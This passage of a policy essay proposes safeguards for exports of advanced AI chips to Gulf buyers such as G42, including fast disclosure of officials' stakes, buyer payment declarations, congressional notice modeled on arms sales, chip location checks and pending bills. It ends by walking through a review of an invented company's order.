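Fast disclosure is easier to require. Senior officials, including the president, must already report most trades in stocks and bonds within 45 days. If the same deadline had covered private stakes and presidents-elect, the sale to Aryam would have become public by March 2, 2025, 74 days before President Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The public instead learned of it from a newspaper eleven months after that deadline.

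### What a buyer would have to declare

Arms exporters already have to disclose certain payments. Congress added this requirement to the arms export law in the 1970s, after learning that Lockheed had bribed foreign officials to buy its aircraft. The State Department's rule, 22 CFR Part 130, covers commercial sales of $500,000 or more to foreign armed forces. Before the department will issue a license, the applicant must report whether it or its vendors paid, offered or agreed to pay at least $5,000 in political contributions or $100,000 in fees or commissions in connection with the sale. If so, it must say who received the money and how much. Committees of Congress can ask to see the reports.

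Congress would need to do more than extend Part 130 to chips, because the political contributions it covers are payments to foreign officials and parties. The World Liberty money came from the buyer's side and went to the families of American officials. The American server maker that fills in the license application would have known nothing about the deal. The buyer would therefore have to sign its own declaration, naming its ultimate owners and listing every large payment or investment that benefited an American official with a say in export policy, or that official's close relatives.

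The declaration would also have to cover payments by anyone who owns or chairs the buyer, and by every other company that person controls. Aryam and G42 are separate companies, so a declaration limited to G42's payments could truthfully have listed none.

American prosecutors would struggle to charge a foreign national security adviser over a false declaration. BIS could respond more effectively by canceling the buyer's approval, which is worth billions of dollars to a company that needs chips to fill its campus. But the president can fire the head of BIS, so the declaration should also go directly to the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each committee that oversees exports.

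### Rules for the decision

BIS now judges companies for the UAE list case by case. Published criteria would replace part of that judgment with facts, such as whether the company passed an unannounced inspection in the past year or how much of its computing time goes to customers of unknown ownership. BIS would publish a page of reasons with each decision. The secretary of commerce could still approve a company that failed a criterion, but would have to sign an explanation.

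The Defense and Energy departments would each write a recommendation, and BIS would publish whether each recommended approval, denial or approval with conditions. The secret evidence behind the recommendations could remain unpublished. The departments already make such recommendations in ordinary license reviews, so the changes would be publishing the outcomes and giving the departments a role in decisions about the list.

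Ceilings limit the damage from one bad decision. If the July 2026 rule had capped G42's imports at 100,000 GB300s, for example, the company would have had to present inspection results before ordering more.

Arms sales offer a model for notifying Congress of chip exports. The president must notify lawmakers before approving a large arms sale, and for most buyers outside NATO they have 30 days to object. For a country like the UAE, the requirement starts at $14 million for major weapons and $50 million for other arms. Jensen Huang puts the price of Nvidia equipment at about $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $50 million buys around 570 GB300s, or eight racks, and G42's 35,000 chips would have come to about 60 times that $50 million threshold.

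The arms procedure rarely stops a sale. Both chambers must pass a resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Congress has never blocked a sale this way. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override him. Committee leaders can also ask for an informal hold, but the administration completed its May 2025 arms sale to the UAE despite one, according to the Center for American Progress. The notice requirement does reliably produce a public document and a month for debate.

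An outside auditor would check afterward whether BIS had followed its own procedure. The Government Accountability Office is the natural choice, because it works for Congress and the president cannot fire its head.

### Checks on the chips

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a signal from a trusted server. Light in optical fiber travels 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen could not reach a server in Abu Dhabi nearly that fast.

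Nvidia is already introducing a version of this. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that verifies a chip's identity and location (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). More than 100,000 chips already use it. Core42, which rents out chips, appears to be covered. But Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what happens to a company that refuses (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*).

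Location checks are accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures reported by Voltgrid News. The Abu Dhabi campus covers 10 square miles, so a check could show that a chip was still in the emirate but not whether it was in a hall run by OpenAI or one run by G42. A well-equipped adversary might be able to fake a chip's location. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip, which matters more than location at a company with many customers.

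Cluster reporting would address that gap. Operators would regularly tell BIS how many chips each cluster contains, how much power it draws and which customers use more than a set amount of compute. BIS could use the reports to check whether operators are within the November 2026 rule's limit on serving Chinese companies.

Inspectors also need the right to arrive without warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the House version of that bill allows "periodic" audits, which could mean scheduled ones, giving operators time to move anything they wanted to hide. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors have long relied on short-notice visits for the same reason. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites itself. That is useful, but Nvidia would be a poor choice as the only inspector because it hopes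 to sell those customers more chips.

### The bills in Congress

Three chip bills could become law within weeks. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for adding a group of them to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so it is the best bill to attach them to. The final text had not been published as of December 4.

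The AI OVERWATCH Act borrows most from the arms-sale model, and Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described it as arms-sale-style oversight. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The bill would give two committees 30 days to review licenses and potentially block them, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026) reported that Mast's committee approved it 42 to 2, with a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to China. In July 2026 senators shortened the ban to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from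 Senator Jim Banks' office.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would do little about sales to Gulf companies. According to Senator Banks's summary, reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the bill would forbid blanket approvals and require Commerce to certify facts to Congress, but only for exports to "countries of concern" such as China. If it had been law in July 2026, BIS could still have issued the UAE rule. Its provisions on Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centers could matter more in Abu Dhabi.

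The Chip Security Act would cover chips sent to the Gulf. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted by Rehman, would give Commerce a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent to any foreign country. Commerce could choose among mechanisms that include location checks and on-site audits. If the president signs the bill this month, the deadline will fall in December 2027, eight months after G42's approval expires.

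The GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips abroad, has already failed once. David Sacks urged senators to drop it, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Roll Call (2026) reported that Nvidia also opposed it and that negotiators removed it from the previous year's defense bill. Banks, its sponsor, says the January 2026 rule on H200 sales incorporated the act's core principles. That rule covers China, so American buyers still have no formal priority over G42.

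The third bill heading for the defense package, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines and has little to do with the Gulf. Together, the three bills would tighten control over where chips go and what China can use. As their sponsors and the press describe them, none would require an official or a buyer to disclose a payment.

### Would the safeguards have made a difference?

The table applies each safeguard to four events as if it had been in force at the time. The entries are judgments, and those on whether a safeguard would have changed a decision are the least certain.

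| Safeguard | January 2025 stake | May 2025 agreements | November 2025 approvals | July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment to an unrelated buyer | Stopped, if the rule bound presidents-elect | Tie gone; deal still likely | Tie gone; approval still likely | Tie gone; promise to MGX easier to trust |
| Recusal | No effect | Might have changed the terms, with Witkoff out | Little effect | Little effect |
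| Disclosure within 45 days | Revealed by March 2025 | Tie known in advance; delay likely | Tie known in advance; delay possible | Tie already public |
| Buyer's declaration | No effect | Missed, with no license application | Tie revealed to Congress before the press | Might have shown whether Aryam paid the other $250 million |
| Published criteria and reasons | No effect | Might have changed the 500,000 figure | Reasons for trusting G42 revealed | Might have changed the promise to MGX |
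| Recorded views of Defense and Energy | No effect | Dissent revealed | Support or dissent revealed | Delayed; might have changed |
| Numerical ceiling | No effect | Changed, if set below 500,000 a year | Changed only by a strict ceiling | Changed, since G42 has no limit |
| 30-day notice to Congress | No effect | Missed, unless it covered agreements | Delayed by a month | Delayed by a month |
| Outside audit | No effect | Little effect | Delayed, while auditors examined G42's past | Evidence on G42's record revealed |
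| Location checks, reporting and inspections | No effect | Could have been a condition | No effect before delivery | Evidence on chips already delivered |

The January column is nearly empty because no export decision was pending when Aryam bought its stake. Only rules governing officials would cover a deal like that.

The most important decision came in May 2025, when two governments agreed on a quantity of chips before the license applications were filed. Half of the procedural safeguards would not have applied to that decision because there was no application to review. Congress could close this gap by requiring the administration to send it any agreement that promises chips to a foreign country, including the number of chips, before BIS approves a shipment under it.

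Early disclosure looks like the most worthwhile safeguard. The officials who opposed the larger quota in May 2025 would have had a much stronger case if everyone involved in the decision had known about the Aryam sale. But disclosure may not have been enough, because shame only works on officials who think they have something to lose. The Journal revealed the sale in January 2026, and five months later BIS still issued the UAE rule, which included a sentence favoring MGX.

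Although the checks on chips would have revealed nothing about money, a government with a year of clean inspection results can credibly defend an approval even when critics have good reason to distrust the people who signed it.

### Objections

Every safeguard takes time, and companies already complain about it. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company that sells in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also said he would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped customers get approval, so sellers may want a predictable answer most of all. A 30-day notice period is short compared with the six months G42 waited for its first chips, but it would be a nuisance for a university ordering 500 chips. The requirement should therefore apply only to much larger orders,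 perhaps starting at 10,000 chips.

Companies also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Mast tested this on November 19, 2026, when he used the export control act to publish license information on Nvidia and AMD sales to China. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) reports that the companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000, some for Alibaba and Tencent. Publishing the quantity and buyer for Gulf sales would reveal less than that, and the Commerce Department itself announced the 35,000 chips for G42. Prices and data center designs can stay secret. Protecting intelligence is harder because a public "no" from the Defense Department might tell a buyer that American agencies had found something. Waiting six months or a year to publish the departments' views would reduce that risk but make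 the check slower.

Congress created the licensing power and can set conditions on its use, as it did for arms sales, which presidents have continued to make to allies. The view that foreign policy belongs to the president is a good argument against letting a committee run it, but not against setting such conditions. A law that forced the president to sell his businesses would face a stronger constitutional objection. Congress could avoid much of that fight by restricting what BIS may approve. For example, it could deny license-free status to any company whose owner or chairman is in business with the president's family. The president could keep his businesses while his partner's company applied for licenses.

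Presidents may also want to bargain with chip exports. Lawfare describes the administration's reversals on chip sales to China as a departure from the long-standing American position that national security export controls are not negotiable. Once chips are negotiable, a rival buyer has reason to wonder what else Washington will accept in exchange. Publishing the official terms, such as matching investment in American data centers, would at least make any private terms easier to spot.

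Committees could misuse any of this against a president of the other party. The evidence on China is reassuring, since a Republican chairman published a Republican administration's license data and Senator Warren backs a bill led by Senator Banks. Investigations of the president's family have been much more partisan. The best protection is a declaration that every buyer fills in under every president. House Republicans spent years investigating payments that Hunter Biden, President Biden's son, received from Ukrainian and Chinese companies. A declaration covering officials' relatives would have required those companies to disclose such payments too, had they sought American chips.

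Gulf governments could also lose patience and buy from China, though G42 has already accepted far heavier demands than a form and a month's notice, such as audits by Microsoft. A ruling family might find questions about its private companies more offensive than those demands, and Huawei's new overseas cloud service makes refusal a little easier than it was in 2025. But a public review would also help buyers. G42's approvals now face investigation by a hostile Congress and may not outlast this president. An approval that survived a public review would be harder for the next president to cancel.

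### Reviewing an invented order

Suppose Sahel Compute, an invented company in a Gulf state, orders 50,000 Nvidia GB300s. The chips would require about 125 megawatts of data center power and $4.4 billion of Nvidia equipment, and would take up 1 percent of Nvidia's yearly output. Running at a third of peak speed, they could do enough computation to reach California's frontier-model threshold in 28 days.

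A state fund owns 60 percent of Sahel, and the ruler's cousin, who chairs it, owns the rest. Sahel's declaration shows that another of the cousin's companies paid $30 million last year for a fifth of a hotel business that belongs to the brother of an assistant secretary at the Commerce Department. The assistant secretary signs a recusal the same day, and the declaration goes to Congress.

BIS then checks the order against its published criteria:

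| Criterion | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Space and power for the chips | 50 megawatts ready, 75 under construction | Room for 20,000 chips now |
| Unannounced inspection | All 300 sampled chips from earlier orders found | Met |
| Customer checks | Sahel caught 7 of 10 disguised test customers; the standard is 9 | Not met |
| Owners and payments | One tie, declared on time | Met, with one official recused |

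By day 30, State and Energy recommend approval, and Defense asks for a smaller first shipment. BIS proposes a license for 20,000 chips. Sahel may use them for its existing customers but may not rent them to new foreign customers until it passes the customer test. The other 30,000 chips have to wait for the second building and another inspection. BIS sends Congress the proposal and its reasons on day 35. Nobody introduces a resolution, and the license takes effect on day 65.

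Once the chips arrive, inspectors check another random 300. If 1 percent of the 20,000 chips have disappeared, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to about 26 percent, so BIS also monitors location data and electricity use.

The cousin's $30 million did not help Sahel in any row of the table. Even if it had been $300 million, the site would still have had power for only 20,000 chips, and Sahel's checks would still have missed three test customers. A competitor reading the published reasons would learn that it needed a finished building and better customer checks.

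The review would be weaker if the hotel business belonged to the president's brother. Nobody could decide in the president's place, and the officials assessing Sahel would all know what the president stood to gain. He could order BIS to approve all 50,000 chips at once, though BIS would have to publish the approval beside its finding that Sahel could plug in only 20,000.
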